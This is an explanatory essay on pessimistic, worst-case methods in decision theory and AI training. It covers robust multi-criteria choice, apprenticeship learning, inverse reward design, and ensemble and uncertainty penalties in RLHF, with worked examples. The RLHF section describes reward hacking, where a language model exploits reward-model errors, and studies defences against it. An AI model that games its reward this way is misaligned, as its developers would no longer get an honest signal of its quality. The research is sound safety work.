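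Real answers can also contradict each other, in which case no utility function fits them all. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* therefore treats a person's utility as random and plans for the worst distribution it might have. For decisions involving several experts, *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) finds a worst-case utility function for each expert and each attribute, then uses these functions to set the decision weights.

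### Unknown weights between criteria

Sometimes people can score every option on several criteria but don't know how much each criterion should count. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* proposes dividing an option's weighted score by the best weighted score any option achieves under the same weights. The robust choice is the option whose lowest ratio, over all possible weights, is highest. Finding an option's lowest ratio only requires checking the cases where a single criterion has all the weight.

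The paper gives an example with five options.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Lowest score | Largest regret | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 44 | 26.7% |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 32 | 6 | 28 | 27.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 1 | 23 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 16 | 16 | 44 | 26.7% |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 24 | 27.3% |

The worst-case rule picks option 1 or 4, and minimax regret picks option 3. Options 2 and 5 tie for the best ratio, and the method takes option 5 because it is never worse than option 2 and sometimes better.

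The ratio has the advantage of not depending on the units of each criterion. If we multiply the three columns by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, option 5 still has the best ratio, but option 3 goes from the smallest regret to the largest. I still find option 5 hard to defend, because its guarantee is only 0.6 percentage points better than that of option 4, which scores nearly twice as high on the first criterion and nearly four times as high on the second. The ratio also depends on where each scale starts. Adding 1,000 to every score on the third criterion would not change which option is best for any known weights, but it would make option 4 the robust choice.

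Limited information about the weights helps much more than changing the rule. Suppose the decision-maker knows that criterion 1 matters at least as much as criterion 2, and criterion 2 at least as much as criterion 3. The paper's method then requires checking only three sets of weights: all the weight on criterion 1, half on each of the first two criteria, and a third on each of the three. Option 1 achieves at least 95 per cent of the best score in all three cases.

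### Learning from an expert

A machine may also have to learn what people want by watching them. In Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), an apprentice watches an expert act in an environment whose reward is unknown. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the absence of collisions, with non-negative weights w that add up to 1. If μ(ψ) lists the long-run feature totals of a policy ψ, and μ_E those of the expert, the apprentice solves

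$$\max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

The expert's behaviour is the baseline, so the apprentice can get at least zero by copying it. The apprentice therefore never has a reason to do nothing unless the expert did nothing.

The algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then lowers the weights most for the features on which that policy did well, so that the others count for more in the next round. At the end, the apprentice picks one of these policies at random and follows it. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

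Syed and Schapire tested this in a simple driving simulator.

| Expert | Expert's driving | Apprentice's driving |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores collisions | fast, 1.1 collisions per second | fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Tries to crash and leave the road | slow, 2.23 collisions per second, often off the road | medium speed, no collisions, stays on the road |
| None | – | medium speed, no collisions, stays on the road |

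The first row shows how the baseline can lead to collisions. The reward might depend only on speed, so an apprentice who must never do worse than a fast expert has to keep driving fast. Slowing down would apparently have avoided the remaining collisions, as it did in the other two rows.

In the last row, the apprentice has no expert to compare itself with, so it maximises its lowest feature total. The features for avoiding collisions and staying on the road are worth at most ½, while even the lowest speed is worth ½. Driving slowly without accidents would therefore have the same worst-case value as driving at medium speed. The algorithm avoids this tie because every feature has a positive weight in every round, so it always gains from driving faster when that is safe.

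The apprentice can improve on the expert only because the designer has specified that speed is good and collisions are bad. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. The worst-case gain is then zero, and the apprentice has to match the expert on every such feature, even where the expert makes mistakes.

### Rewards written for a different situation

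Designers often forget something when they write a reward function themselves. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt and doesn't mention lava. If the robot takes the written reward literally, it may drive into lava.

Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Apart from any prior beliefs, it considers reward functions equally likely if they would have led to equally good behaviour in the training environment. Training included no lava, so the robot concludes that lava might have any value. It then samples a set of plausible reward functions and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across them.

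This works only with a reference point. In a hypothetical example, a robot can take a dirt road or a shortcut across unfamiliar ground.

| Possible reward function | Dirt road | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The ground is harmless | 6 | 8 |
| The ground is dangerous | 5 | 1 |

The worst-case rule picks the dirt road, whose lowest value is 5. But adding 10 to both numbers in the second row changes the lowest values to 6 for the dirt road and 8 for the shortcut, so the rule then picks the shortcut. The addition doesn't change which route is better under the second reward function, since the dirt road is still ahead by 4.

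If the robot instead measures everything relative to the dirt road, the added constant cancels out. The shortcut is then worth +2 or −4, so the robot stays on the road.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. One gives the robot's starting position a value of zero under every reward function, so a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. Another uses the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, so an uncertain robot tries to behave much as it did then. The second worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were like the training maps apart from the lava.

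Taking the worst reward function separately at each step also worked much better than taking it once for the whole path. This is more conservative, since a different reward function can apply at each step. But it helps because the robot has only a limited sample of reward functions, and it is easier to find one that penalises lava than one that captures the worst case for every type of ground at once.

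On maps with 5 per cent lava, this robot avoided lava more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and might misclassify it as the target.

The main drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If the shortcut were worth 1,000 more than the dirt road under one reward function and 1 less under another, the robot would still take the dirt road. They expect robots will need to ask the designer about such cases, much as a single question helped the patient.

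### Pessimism in training language models

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which is called reward hacking.

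A common precaution is to train several reward models and lower the reward of an answer when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such methods are versions of one formula. If K reward models give an answer the scores r₁, …, r_K, its pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big).$$

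This quantity approaches the average score as τ grows and the lowest score as τ approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals μ − σ²/(2τ), where μ is their mean and σ² is their variance.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it 0.

| τ | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/2τ |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
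| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

If all ten models scored another answer 0.6, the first answer would rank above it at τ = 1 and below it at τ = 0.1. In the last row, the variance formula gives a reward below every model's score, which is more pessimistic than the worst case. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this formula for small groups of reward models, because finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent with five models.

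Earlier work has also found that taking the lowest score can work less well than taking the average when the reward models are few or too similar. Taking the minimum discards all the other scores. If every reward model makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to penalise.

Pessimism doesn't make the language model useless, because training also penalises it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version before this training. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

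$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If pessimism lowers every answer's reward to the same value, the last factor cancels out, and the language model behaves like the reference model and loses the improvement that training could have brought. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to β, but they acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles. I see no general reason why trust in the reward model should match the permitted distance from the reference model.

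#### Penalising unusual answers

A single reward model can also give pessimistic estimates if there is some other measure, s, of its uncertainty. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general form r − λs, where a larger λ makes the method more conservative.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives such a penalty from a worst case. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features h, and the errors Δ in the weights lie in an ellipsoid, ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ B, where Σ describes how much the features varied in answers from the reference model. The lowest possible reward is then at least the estimated reward minus

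$$\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h}.$$

If the features vary independently, a feature that varied a tenth as much in the reference answers gets ten times the penalty for the same value. The paper then adds a reference vector, so that the penalty measures distance from typical answers instead of from zero.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses a similar idea when a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the best. The authors train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. The system always returns one of the N answers, so even extreme pessimism only makes it choose the most typical one.

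The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of reasoning problems. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on answers to problems like those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Problems | Reward only, best N | Reward only, N = 512 | Reward and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
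| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Without the penalty, results eventually got worse as the system had more answers to choose from. The penalty prevented most of this decline on GSM8K. But on the other two sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model, so these results mainly show that the reward model was poor. We can't infer from them how much pessimism would worsen results with a good one.

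The GSM8K results do give a small indication. In a separate test, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2 to 81.0 per cent as the penalty's weight in the score went from 0 to 0.8, then fell to 79.8 per cent when only the penalty counted. Yu and colleagues also criticise an earlier method, which keeps the distribution of chosen answers close to the original, as too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including better ones.

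#### When people want different things

A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons may mainly reflect the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues' *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead learns a reward function r_i for each group and trains the language model for whichever group is worst off. *Projection Optimization* (2025) writes the objective as

$$\max_\pi\Big[\min_i\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

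where the last term again penalises distance from the reference model. *MPO* (2025) shows that this is the same as training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights that make the best achievable result as low as possible.

The maximin rule can impose a large loss on the majority for a small gain to the minority. If one policy scores 9 for the majority and 4 for the minority, and another scores 6 and 5, the rule chooses the second. With a minority of 10 per cent, the average score falls from 8.5 to 5.9. Whether that is fair is a moral question, but the rule also assumes that a 5 means the same for both groups. Comparisons between answers can't establish this, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its preferences unchanged but may change which group counts as the worst off.

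The rule also depends on how well the developers know what the minority wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF's answers score worse for the minority as its share of the data shrinks, because the minority's reward function becomes harder to estimate. The paper proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that data from the majority can also improve the estimate for the minority.
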